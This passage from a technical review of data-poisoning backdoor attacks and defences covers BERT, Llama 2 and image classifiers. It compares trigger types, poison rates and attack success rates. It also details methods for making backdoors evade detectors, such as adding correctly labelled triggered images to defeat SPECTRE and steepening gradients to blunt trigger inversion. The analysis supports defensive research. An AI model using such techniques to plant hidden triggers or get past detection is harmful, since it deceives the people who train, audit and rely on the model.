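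The effect on a LoRA layer is less clear. Training can adjust L freely, so the scaled layer can represent the same corrections as an unscaled one. The scaling changes only the starting point and how fast training moves each component, much as a higher learning rate would. Comparing it with plain LoRA at several learning rates would show whether the benefit has anything to do with frequency.

The third change is gradient alignment. The defender needs a small set of trustworthy examples, 96 in the BERT experiments. At each step, the method computes the gradient *g* on the untrusted data and the gradient *g_c* on trustworthy data, and replaces *g* with

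(1 − μ)·(|g·g_c| / ‖g_c‖²)·g_c + μ·g.

The first term points along the clean gradient, whatever the untrusted data contain, and *g* affects only its length. For BERT, μ rose from 0 to 0.1 during training, so a small part of the original gradient remained.

The next table gives the ASR on SST-2 for four kinds of trigger, including two that rewrite the whole text in a certain sentence structure or style. The poison rate was 10%, presumably of the whole training set.

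| Training method | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 77.2% | 91.0–91.7% |
| LoRA | 65.6% | 96.2% | 53.0% | 57.2% | 88.6–89.1% |
| Alignment | 90.1% | 100% | 86.4% | 70.6% | 90.1–91.4% |
| LoRA and scaling | 42.8% | 75.2% | 37.4% | 54.2% | 86.9–87.8% |
| LoRA and alignment | 24.9% | 20.1% | 38.9% | 45.8% | 80.6–83.2% |
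| All three | 12.9% | 19.0% | 25.1% | 33.2% | 86.5–87.8% |

The full method works well. Its ASR of 12.9% against inserted words is close to what an unpoisoned classifier with 87% clean accuracy would produce through ordinary mistakes. The method lowers clean accuracy by four to five points with this model, and by less with larger ones.

Alignment alone hardly helped, even though at least 90% of the weight in each update was on the clean direction. When all of the network's weights were trainable, a small remainder of the poisoned gradient was enough to plant the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues' learning curves are consistent with this. Combined with LoRA, alignment produced the largest drops in ASR for three of the four triggers, but the model learned the clean task poorly. Adding the scaling recovered 3 to 7 points of clean accuracy.

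Scaling is the only part that tests the frequency account. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues added it to LoRA without alignment, the ASR fell by 16 to 23 points for three of the triggers and by 3 points for writing style. In the same comparison on three other models (a larger BERT and two versions of the related RoBERTa), the ASR rose in four of the twelve cases. On AG News, a four-class news dataset, the ASR with scaling was still 99.9% for the inserted sentence and 97.5% for sentence structure. Alignment with LoRA reduced these to 4.1% and 8.2%. Scaling therefore seems mainly to help the restricted model learn the clean task, with an uneven effect on the backdoor.

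The results on larger models give even less support to the frequency account, because a defence that follows clean gradients should weaken a backdoor of any frequency. For GPT2-XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the researchers kept μ at 0, so every gradient they gave to the optimiser pointed along the gradient of a batch from 128 trustworthy examples, and the poisoned data could change only the length of the step. The ASR on Llama 2 was 10.6% for inserted words, 13.9% for the sentence, 26.9% for sentence structure and 39.0% for style.

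Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style trigger resists their method on SST-2 because it is less conspicuous and so has a higher mapping frequency. Their filter could not confirm this, because texts in the trigger style also share one label. If the network's outputs on those texts varied more, the reason might only be that the attack fails more often. The pattern also depends on the dataset. On HSOL, a set of posts labelled for hate speech, the full method left a lower ASR for style (10.6%) than for inserted words (24.3%).

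### How quickly the output changes around a triggered image

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, measured the smoothness of backdoors in image classifiers without splitting the data by label. They searched for the smallest change to the trigger area of a triggered image that changed the network's prediction. The average size of this change over many images is the trigger's effective radius. A large radius means the output changes slowly around triggered inputs, so many imperfect copies of the trigger also work.

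For the *BadNets* attack, the radius was much larger than for the classification of clean images, so the backdoor tolerated more noise. This is better evidence of smoothness than the frequency ratios, because the search crosses the boundary between the target label and the other labels.

The comparison may still favour the backdoor. The search could change only the trigger's pixels, which for a nine-pixel patch means 27 of the 3,072 colour values. If the radius for clean images allows changes anywhere in the picture, as measures of robustness usually do, that search has many more ways to succeed. The backdoor's radius also cannot exceed the trigger strength α, because restoring the original pixels changes only the trigger area and, in a working backdoor, changes the prediction.

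The large radius is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a slightly shifted patch often fails, because such a shift changes the pixel values a lot even if it looks small to a person.

Backdoors are easier to detect when the network's output changes slowly around the trigger. Trigger inversion, a defence that searches for a hidden trigger by following the network's gradients, works best when the output slopes gently towards the trigger over a wide area. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well one such defence recognised backdoored networks.

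Zhu and colleagues then altered the poisoned data so that the output changed quickly around the trigger. The backdoors still worked, with an ASR generally above 95%, but trigger inversion became much less effective. For the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, the same defence's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.55. Ordinary poisoning therefore tends to produce a gentle slope, but an attack can succeed without one.

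Zhu and colleagues add that the steeper backdoor is harder to learn, since the loss on the poisoned examples stays higher early in training. Spectral bias predicts this. To support the claim, they tested a defence that looks for examples the network learns unusually fast, after which the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% for a steep backdoor and 91.6% for the ordinary version of the same attack. This is weak evidence because the ordinary version already survived almost intact. The altered training data also differ in more than the slope, so the slower learning could have another cause.

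### Measurements that would settle the question

The simplest check on Wu, Zhang and colleagues' result is to apply their filter to clean texts that all have the same label. If the high-frequency ratio is as low as for triggered texts, the difference they found comes from the number of labels. A second control would use randomly chosen texts without a trigger, relabelled with the target label. If the ratio is also low for these texts but the network learns them slowly, the ratio does not predict learning speed.

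A better measurement would filter clean texts together with their triggered copies, so that the measured function includes the change in label between them. The distance between texts would have to be chosen carefully. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compare embeddings position by position, so inserting one word near the beginning shifts all the later words, and the filter may treat a text and its triggered copy as far apart.

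Another test is a backdoor that sends each class to a different wrong label, as in Cinà and colleagues' experiments with deep networks. The labels of the triggered examples then vary as much as the clean labels. If the network still learned these examples much faster than the clean task, a constant label could not explain the difference.

One could fade a trigger into an image gradually and record the network's output at each step, repeating this throughout training. Doing the same along a path between two clean images from different classes would show how steep the ordinary task is over an equal distance. Spectral bias predicts that, among triggers with the same poison rate and target label, those that require the steepest change will be learned last. A test would need triggers that differ in steepness but are equally reliable and equally distinct from the ordinary variation of clean images,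 because Flynn and colleagues found that a trigger's direction also affects how well it works.

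## Whether harder-to-notice triggers are harder to learn

Spectral bias and the scaling laws both imply that a weaker trigger is harder to learn, so an attacker who wants a trigger that nobody notices might have to poison more images or accept a lower ASR. The size of this tradeoff depends on who or what is looking for the trigger, such as a person, a program that scans the dataset, or a defender who examines the trained network.

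### What the shortcut account predicts for each kind of stealth

A trigger is stealthy to the human eye if a person sees nothing odd in a poisoned image. The shortcut account does not directly predict whether such triggers are harder to learn, because it concerns how easily the network can extract a trigger. Hiding a trigger from people weakens the attack only if it also makes the trigger harder for the network to extract. The 3-by-3 patch that changes 27 colour values by 0.5 moves an image by a distance of about 2.6. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same distance changes each value by about 12 levels out of 255, which a person might notice. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by less than 2 levels. Triggers in large images can therefore be strong in the sense of the scaling laws but too faint to see.

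A trigger is stealthy in the dataset if a program finds nothing suspicious when it searches the training data for wrong labels, repeated patterns or unusually low losses. The shortcut account does predict that this kind of stealth makes a trigger harder to learn, because a trigger works by being a regularity that training can pick up. Using fewer poisoned images, keeping their labels correct or varying the pattern from image to image makes the regularity harder for a program to find, but also gives the network less to learn from. No working trigger can be perfectly stealthy in this sense, since a detector built to look for the right pattern could find whatever the network found, so the attacker depends on the defender not knowing what to look for.

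The third kind of stealth concerns the network's latent representations, the lists of numbers that its last hidden layer passes to the final classification step. A poisoned image is hidden in this sense if its representation looks like those of clean images from the target class. A network that has learned a shortcut can classify an image as "airplane" because of the wings or because of the patch, and it will probably represent the two cases differently. To hide the difference, the attacker has to make the network less likely to rely on the trigger alone, which should lower the ASR.

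### Blended patterns and the human eye

In 2017, Chen and colleagues proposed laying a faint second picture over the whole image instead of pasting a patch onto it. The poisoned image is

x̃ = (1 − a)·x + a·T,

where x is the original image, T the pattern and a its opacity. *BaDExpert* (2023), a proposal for a defence, used a cartoon cat at an opacity of 20%. If the cartoon and the photograph typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value changes by 0.06, or about 15 levels out of 255. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, this adds up to a distance of about 3.3, which is more than the patch achieves. The blended pattern has lower contrast but is no weaker as a trigger.

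Networks learn this trigger readily, and it is hard to remove. Wu and colleagues found that it resisted most of the defences they tested on four datasets. They suggest this is partly because the pattern is the same in every image, and that the attack trades stealth for effectiveness.

An experiment with people supports that last point. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) mixed 25 traffic-sign photographs with triggered versions of the same photographs and asked 40 people which of the 50 images were genuine. The participants had learned beforehand how the attacks work. The table gives the share of wrong answers for each kind of trigger.

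| Trigger | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Slight warping of the image | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The participants missed fewer blended images than patched ones, although Wu and colleagues list the blended trigger as invisible and the patch as visible. Participants would have missed a fainter pattern more often, so the result applies only to the opacity that Nguyen and Tran used. Even so, it makes the success of blended triggers poor evidence that a trigger can be both invisible and easy to learn.

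Lowering the opacity of a trigger pattern makes it harder to learn. Wu and colleagues counted how often a network classified a training image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. This happened less often to poisoned images as the opacity or the poison rate rose, but it was rarer for poisoned images than for clean ones only when both were high enough.

The attacker can partly avoid this problem by using a faint pattern in the training images and a stronger one at test time. Chen and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and it fits the linear theory. Wu and colleagues tested different opacities and found that networks that had learned a faint pattern responded well to stronger versions of it. The stronger pattern is easier to notice, but by test time nobody may be inspecting the images one by one.

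### Triggers that differ from image to image

A sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA) uses a separate network to hide a short string in each poisoned image. The pixel changes are faint, cover the whole image, and differ from one image to the next, so the poisoned images have only the hidden string in common.

*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) compares blended and sample-specific (SSBA) triggers at the same low poison rates on a dataset with 100 classes and 50,000 training images. When the attacker poisoned one image from each of the 99 non-target classes, the ASR was 37.5% for the blended trigger and 1.4% for SSBA. With five images from each class, it was 81.5% and 43.4%. Choosing the five images with a learned selection method instead of at random raised the ASR to 93.3% for the blended trigger and 48.8% for SSBA, a larger gain for the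 blended trigger.

In their transfer-learning experiments, Abad and colleagues tested SSBA and WaNet, the warping attack in the last row of the previous table. The table below combines their best results with the earlier ones. Its last row gives the poison rates that *BaDExpert* used in its tests, which indicate how many poisoned images a researcher thought each attack needed. All rates are shares of the whole training set.

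| Measurement | Patch | Blended | SSBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with 0.2% poisoned, 100 classes | – | 37.5% | 1.4% | – |
| ASR with 1% poisoned, 100 classes | – | 81.5% | 43.4% | – |
| Best ASR with 0.5% poisoned, mostly frozen layers | – | – | 50% | 12% |
| Best ASR with 2% poisoned, mostly frozen layers | 99% | – | 90% | 59% |
| Poison rate chosen in *BaDExpert* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2% | 5%, plus 10% with correct labels |

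The 12% for WaNet is barely above Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline of about 10%. They conclude that such triggers may be impractical for an attacker who controls little of the data. This may be too pessimistic when all of a network's layers are trained. A frozen network cannot learn to detect a slight warp, and Nguyen and Tran reached an ASR of nearly 100% by training the whole network, although with far more poisoned images.

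The ranking fits the prediction that a trigger is harder to learn if it varies from image to image, as the sticker did in the attack on self-driving systems. But SSBA is both fainter and more variable than the blended pattern, and none of these comparisons separates the two properties. Comparing the two triggers at the same magnitude would show how much of the difference comes from variation.

Wu and colleagues also found that two variable triggers, SSBA and WaNet, generally worked less well on a VGG network than on networks with connections that skip layers. The blended pattern worked about equally well on all of them, and the patch did especially well on VGG. They also measured how sharply the loss on poisoned images rises when the network's weights change slightly. The rise was very steep for SSBA and WaNet, and gentler than on clean images for several fixed triggers. A steep rise suggests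 a fragile backdoor, and Abad and colleagues found that brief retraining dramatically cut the ASR of SSBA and WaNet. But steepness cannot be a general measure of how hard a trigger is to learn, because it was also high for the ordinary patch.

### Why extra poisoned images are not free

An attacker can make up for a faint or variable trigger by poisoning more images, but this makes the poisoning easier to find in the dataset. Wu and colleagues ran attacks at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, the ASR mostly rose with the poison rate. After defences that retrain the network on a small set of clean images, the ASR often rose with the poison rate at first and then dropped sharply at higher rates. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so retraining changes its weights more. In one case, a network's accuracy on the clean images used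 for retraining was 99% at a poison rate of 5% and 92% at 10%.

Another defence isolates the training images whose loss falls fastest. In a test against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all 500 were at 10%. With one target class, a 10% rate poisons every image in that class, which leaves the trigger as the easiest cue for the label. The higher rate therefore strengthens the backdoor but makes the poisoned images easier to find.

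### Warped images and the noise mode

WaNet bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, moving each pixel a small distance in a direction that changes smoothly across the picture. The attacker generates one set of movements at random and uses it for every poisoned image. In the test with human participants, the warped images misled people far more often than images with the other triggers.

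Nguyen and Tran varied the strength of the warp and the number of points that define it. The ASR was lower when either value was low, and they suggest that the network treated the barely changed images as ordinary ones with wrong labels. As they raised the values, the ASR climbed to nearly 100% and levelled off. At their standard setting, the warp was almost invisible and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.55%, so making the trigger more noticeable stopped helping beyond a certain point. They warped and relabelled 10% of the training images, and at a lower rate the ASR would presumably level off only at higher values.

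Nguyen and Tran also found that a network trained only on clean and warped images did not learn the warp itself. Clean accuracy and ASR were both high, but the backdoor could be exposed by Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign any image to a given class. For the class "airplane", this patch was large and airplane-like for a clean network but only a few scattered points for the backdoored one. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the backdoored network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping. One likely source of these artefacts is blurring, because moving a pixel by a fraction of its width averages it with its neighbours.

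To prevent this, they added a "noise mode" to training. They warped a further 20% of the images with the same movements plus a random movement at every pixel, and kept the correct labels. These images have the same kind of artefacts but not the exact warp, so the artefacts no longer predict the target label. The network then had to learn the smooth warp itself. On CIFAR-10 it classified 93.55% of the randomly disturbed images correctly, close to its 94.15% on clean images. The smallest patch Neural Cleanse could find looked like that of a clean network.

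This is good evidence for the shortcut account. In the original training data, the artefacts and the warp predicted the target label equally well, and the network seems to have relied on the artefacts even though it could learn the warp. The evidence is indirect, though, because Neural Cleanse finds any small pattern that changes the prediction, which need not be the cue that the network uses on warped images. A better test would be to train a network without the noise mode and then show it images with a different warp. If it still classified them as "airplane", it would be relying on something that all warps share. Nobody measured the complexity of the two cues. The artefacts are probably simpler, since a filter that covers a few pixels can detect them, while recognising a particular warp requires comparing movements across the image.

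### Hiding poisoned images inside the network

A network trained on poisoned data usually represents the poisoned images and the clean images of the target class as two separate clusters. Several defences look for these clusters and delete the smaller one. Khaddaj and colleagues list this separation among the assumptions that defences make about attacks and that an attacker can deliberately violate. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to violate it by changing only the training data.

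They offer two compatible explanations for the separation. The network may need a very strong internal signal for the trigger to override the image's ordinary content. Or it may learn a separate shortcut rule for the poisoned images, in which case nothing would make it represent the two groups alike. Both explanations suggest making the trigger less reliable, so that the network also has to use the rest of the image.

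Qi and colleagues therefore added the trigger to some images and left their labels correct. In their version of the blended attack on CIFAR-10, 150 triggered images (0.3% of the training set) had the target label, and the number of triggered images with correct labels varied. The pattern in the training images was slightly fainter and missing a random half of its 16 pieces, while the test images had the complete pattern. The table gives the ASR before and after SPECTRE, the strongest defence they tested, which looks for clusters, removes suspicious images and retrains the network.

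| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | ASR | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

The first 150 correctly labelled images with the trigger hid most of the poisoning and lowered the ASR by 12.5 points. Adding more lowered it by another 20 points but hid little more. These images also provide the test of predictivity that the shortcut explanation called for, because they show the trigger without the target label. The ASR fell steadily as their number grew, so the trigger's predictivity does matter. But the backdoor still worked on more than half of the test images when only a quarter of the triggered training images had the target label.

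Part of the reason is that the trigger was stronger at test time. When Qi and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing, the ASR was only 52.1%, and SPECTRE removed more of the poisoned images (28.0%). The 37-point drop from the plain blended attack's 89.0% is a fairer estimate of how much an unreliable trigger lowers the ASR. Lowering the poison rate did not achieve what the counterexamples did. With 50 poisoned images and no counterexamples, the plain blended attack had an ASR of 69.7%, and SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images.

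Their patch version had an ASR of 97.5%, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary patch, and SPECTRE removed none of its poisoned images. Each training image contained one of four patches at low opacity, and the attacker put two fully opaque patches on each test image. The trigger is therefore quite visible at test time, even though the attack is well hidden inside the network.

Qi and colleagues could still find some difference between the poisoned and clean images in these attacks when they used the true labels to draw the best boundary. The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. Qi and colleagues note that attackers who control the training process, and not just the data, have made the two groups completely indistinguishable.

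Whether a poisoned image is hidden also depends on the detector. Nguyen and Tran found that a defence based on the main direction of variation in the latent representations could not separate WaNet images from clean ones. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) confirms this, reporting that the defence caught 0.9% of WaNet images. But SCAn, which also analyses latent representations, caught 87.4% of the same images, and the paper's own method, which uses gradients, caught 97.8%.

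### A tendency with exceptions

A large change to an image can look natural. Color Backdoor, an attack from 2023, shifts the colours of every pixel by the same amount. Shifting all values by 20 levels out of 255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 4.3, more than the patch or the blended pattern does, but the result may look to a person like a photograph taken in different light. The shift also survives the random crops and flips that can remove a small patch. But ordinary photographs already differ a lot in brightness, and Flynn and colleagues found that triggers work less well along directions in which clean images vary. This suggests that a change of tint would be easier to learn than an equal change of brightness, if tint varies less among the clean images.

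Optimised triggers are the clearest exceptions to the trade-off. The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues was faint, but networks learned it within one epoch. However, optimising it required a network already trained on clean data for the task. Other attacks, such as LIRA, learn an invisible trigger and the network's weights together. Wu and colleagues class these as attacks that need control of the training process, which is much more than the ability to add some images to a dataset.

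A trigger doesn't have to be noticeable to be easy to learn, but among triggers of the same design, fainter ones tend to be harder to learn, as with the blended pattern and the warp. In *FreqDoor*, too, reducing a trigger's share of the image improved image quality and lowered the ASR. The attacker can often compensate with more poisoned images, a stronger trigger at test time or access to a trained network. Compensating is hardest when the attacker weakens the regularity itself, by giving some triggered images their correct labels or by changing the pattern from image to image. Both changes make the trigger a worse cue for the network, regardless of how visible it is to a person.

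## Triggers made of syntax, style or meaning

Almost all the triggers discussed so far were fixed patterns, and even WaNet warped every poisoned image in the same way. An attacker can also use a property with no fixed form or position, such as the grammar of a sentence, the style of a text or the colour of a car. Two sentences with the same grammar may share no words. If networks learn triggers because triggers are simple, such a property should be hard to learn, and attacks that use it should fail or need far more poisoned data.

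Most of these attacks succeed, and there are three possible explanations. The poisoned examples may share simple surface traces, such as words that the rewriting program overuses. The syntax, style or meaning used as the trigger may be simple for a model that learned about grammar and style before it was trained on any poisoned data. Or a trigger may not have to be simple if there are enough poisoned examples.

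### A sentence structure

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger, with a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. They paraphrased part of the training data into this structure using a program called SCPN, which turned "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." They then gave the paraphrases the target label and trained classifiers on the mixture of paraphrased and unchanged data.

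On the SST-2 film reviews, the syntactic trigger had an attack success rate of 98.2% on BERT, while inserting either a few rare words or a fixed sentence reached 100%. The syntactic trigger did better on two larger datasets, reaching 99.2% on a set of offensive and inoffensive posts and 99.9% on the AG News articles. Poisoning with the syntactic trigger lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.2% to 90.9%.

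The poison rate was 20% of the training set, or about 1,400 of the 6,920 sentences in SST-2. Turner and colleagues needed to poison only 75 of 50,000 images for a patch. But Qi, Li and colleagues chose the rate that gave the highest ASR while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, so 20% is not the minimum the trigger needs. They suspect that an abstract trigger needs more data, which would explain why the trigger did worst on the smallest dataset.

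Clean fine-tuning also weakened the syntactic trigger more on that dataset. After they fine-tuned the backdoored BERT again on clean film reviews, the trigger's ASR was 91.5%, even though they had raised the poison rate to 30% for this test. The ASR of inserted words and sentences stayed above 99%. On the two larger datasets, the extra training barely affected the syntactic trigger.

The structure's rarity also mattered. Among six structures tested on SST-2, the ASR rose from 88.9% for one that 32% of the original sentences already had to 96.9% for the rarest. The shortcut account predicts this, because an ordinary negative review with the trigger structure is a counterexample to the attacker's rule. The rarest structure, used in the example above, had a reported share of 0.01%, or about one sentence in the training set. That seems too few for such an ordinary English pattern, so the automatic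 parser may have missed some.

### A writing style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a program that rewrites text in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. In the Bible style, "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became a sentence that begins "This is a mighty work of the lord". With the Bible style as the trigger, the ASR on BERT was 94.7% on SST-2, 90.7% on a hate-speech dataset and 97.6% on AG News. Triggers made of inserted words or sentences reached more than 99% on all three.

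They also trained the model on a second task, telling poisoned examples from clean ones. An attacker who can only supply data couldn't add this task. Without it, the ASR on SST-2 fell to 92.2%. They tuned the poison rate separately for each attack, and their example run for the Bible style uses 20%.

The next table compares the triggers for BERT on SST-2. The last row gives the results of ordinary fine-tuning from Wu, Zhang and colleagues' tests of their defence MuScleLoRA.

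| Experiment | Inserted words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Li and colleagues, 20% poisoned for the structure | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | – |
| Qi, Chen and colleagues, rate tuned for each trigger | 100% | 100% | – | 94.7% |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 10% poisoned for every trigger | 94.6% | 99.9% | 93.5% | 77.2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because every trigger in it has the same poison rate. The syntactic trigger did almost as well as inserted words, while the style trigger did much worse. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) states more generally that syntax and style are less effective triggers than words. These results clearly support that claim for style, but only barely for syntax.

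Even the lower figures may be too high, because rewriting can change what a sentence means. Qi, Chen and colleagues also attacked networks that had no backdoor, rewriting each sentence in different styles up to 50 times until the network misclassified one version. This worked for 91.5% of SST-2 sentences on BERT. When annotators read 200 of the successful rewrites, they found that only 49.5% kept the original sentiment. A single rewrite will change the sentiment less often, because the search selects for bad rewrites. Still, if the program accidentally turns a negative review into a positive one, that counts as a success for the backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also suggests that style transfer may change the true labels of sentences. To correct for this, researchers would have to subtract the errors that an unpoisoned network makes on the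 same rewritten texts.

### The colour of a car

In images, the trigger can be part of the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a network classify green cars as birds. They call this a semantic backdoor because the attacker can activate it with an unmodified photograph of a green car. They also tried racing stripes on cars and vertically striped walls behind cars as triggers.

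CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 with a striped wall behind them. The attacker trained on all but three images of each kind, so the backdoor for green cars used 27 images, or about 0.05% of the dataset. The attack success rate reached almost 100% and then declined gradually as training continued without the attacker.

This figure is not comparable with the poison rates of ordinary attacks. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages their updates. The attacker was one of 100 participants and controlled its own training. It put 20 backdoor images in every batch of 64, repeating them many times, then multiplied its update by 100 so that the average was close to its own model. When it only poisoned its data and submitted an ordinary update, one round of participation did not plant the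 backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the backdoor's success on 1,000 cropped and rotated copies of three held-out images. The results show that the backdoor still works after small changes to those images, but three images are too few to tell whether the network learned a general rule about green cars.

They also planted an ordinary pixel pattern. For that pattern, the attacker had to train on 20,000 clean images instead of 640 to keep the network from classifying most inputs as birds. This doesn't show that the colour is easier to learn, because the pixel pattern has to work on any image and the colour only on cars. The striped wall worked better than the green cars, and they suggest this is because green cars look more like the other participants' images. If so, the other participants' training would overwrite the green-car backdoor sooner, much as common sentence structures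 make weaker triggers than rare ones.

A green car is also a fairly concrete trigger. Green is a simple property of pixels, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 already has to recognise cars. The backdoor only has to combine the two to label green cars as birds. It can't rely on colour alone, because a network that called everything green a bird would misclassify frogs and images with lawns in them.

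### Traces that rewriting leaves behind

Paraphrasing programs tend to reuse the same wording. Qi, Li and colleagues give seven example paraphrases, all of which start with "when", "as", "that", "because" or "if", and two of which start with "When you see". A network could detect most of the poisoned sentences by their first word, with no knowledge of grammar. Seven sentences are a small sample, but the trigger's sentence structure requires an opening of this kind.

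The paraphrases were also unusually predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. It averaged 187 for the paraphrased sentences, 224 for ordinary film reviews and 302 for reviews with inserted words. This may be partly because Qi, Li and colleagues discarded paraphrases with very high perplexity. Annotators could hardly tell the remaining ones from human writing, but a network might be able to detect that they are more predictable.

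The experiment with six structures is a better test. The most common structure, a plain subject and verb phrase, appeared in 32% of the original sentences. Suppose half of those, or 16% of the whole set, were negative. If the network had learned to answer "positive" whenever it saw this structure, it would have got about 89% of those negative sentences wrong instead of the usual 10% or so, and clean accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points. Measured clean accuracy was 86.6%, less than 4 points below the figure for the rarest structure.

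The network therefore treated paraphrased sentences differently from human sentences with the same structure, so it must have relied on something the paraphraser added. This could be particular words or blandness. It could also be finer grammatical habits, because the structures describe only the top two levels of a sentence's grammar. The calculation is rough, but the gap between 4 and 13 points is large.

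Two defences give mixed evidence about what the trace is. One translates each test sentence into Chinese and back. For BERT on SST-2, this lowered the ASR of the structure only from 98.2% to 91.6%, but that of inserted words from 100% to 49.9%. Translation replaces much of the paraphraser's wording, so the backdoor cannot depend on exact phrases, although words such as "when" and "if" would often survive. The other defence uses SCPN to give every test sentence the plain subject-and-verb structure. This lowered the ASR to 62.0%, whereas an unpoisoned BERT misclassified only about one in five sentences rewritten this way. Some of the trigger therefore seems to remain after the structure is gone, as expected if the network had partly learned to recognise SCPN's output. However, SCPN may not always have produced the requested structure.

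Qi, Chen and colleagues define style as common patterns of word choice and sentence construction, so a style trigger leaves surface traces by definition. A network can recognise much of the Bible style from words such as "lord", "mighty" and "thereof". *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that more distinct styles, such as that of the Bible, may be more effective triggers but are also easier to spot. Later work on defences finds that word-label statistics can expose syntactic poisoning and that shallow models can learn it.

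Images have similar problems. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used face masks and sunglasses as triggers in federated learning. They varied the object's colour between black and white while keeping its type, its position and the number of poisoned images the same, and the ASR changed significantly. If the network had learned "wears sunglasses" as a concept, the colour would not have mattered. However, the task was to classify hair colour, so a black or white object near the hair may have interfered with the ordinary features. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes semantic triggers that an image-editing model adds to photographs, such as sunglasses on a face. These look more natural than a pasted object, but the editing model could leave its own traces, as a paraphraser can.

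### What a pretrained model already represents

BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before it was fine-tuned on film reviews. If its internal representations already separate sentences by grammar, a classifier can use grammar as easily as a rare word. A syntactic trigger would then be simple for BERT even though it is complex as a function of the raw text.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested the general idea behind this explanation, without backdoors. They ask how easily a classifier can extract a feature from a pretrained representation, and whether this predicts which features the model will use after fine-tuning. They call the property extractability and measure it by minimum description length (MDL). A classifier receives the labelled examples in blocks. It trains on the blocks it has seen and then predicts the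 labels of the next one, and the cost is the number of bits needed to correct its predictions:

MDL = n₁ + Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which cost one bit each, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels after training on the first *i* blocks. A label that the classifier predicts with 99% confidence costs 0.014 bits, and a pure guess costs one bit. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a low MDL.

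Each dataset had a target feature *t*, which always determined the label, and a spurious feature *s*, which usually occurred with *t*. The relative extractability of the target feature is MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is high when *t* is easier to extract than *s*. Lovering and colleagues added examples that contained *s* without *t* and counted how many the model needed before it stopped relying on *s*.

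In their first experiment, they trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, the network learned to use the 1 without error when only 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The MDL of the matching rule was about a thousand times that of the presence of a 2.

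They then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. With "wounds" in place of "wound", it has only the spurious one. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable. The rank correlation between the target's extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models did not rely on the spurious feature even if the training data contained no counterexamples.

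Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They also generated their sentences from simple grammars, which lack most of the variety of real text. Still, their result is directly relevant to the syntactic trigger. In the poisoned reviews, the intended structure and the paraphraser's traces always occur together and both predict the target label, so the network should rely on whichever it can extract more easily.

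Which of the two that is depends on the model and its pretraining:

- *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa comes to prefer linguistic features over surface ones, but only after pretraining on abundant data.
- *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave language models examples that fitted two rules equally well. On two datasets of sentence pairs, a base model tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while its instruction-tuned version tended to follow meaning.
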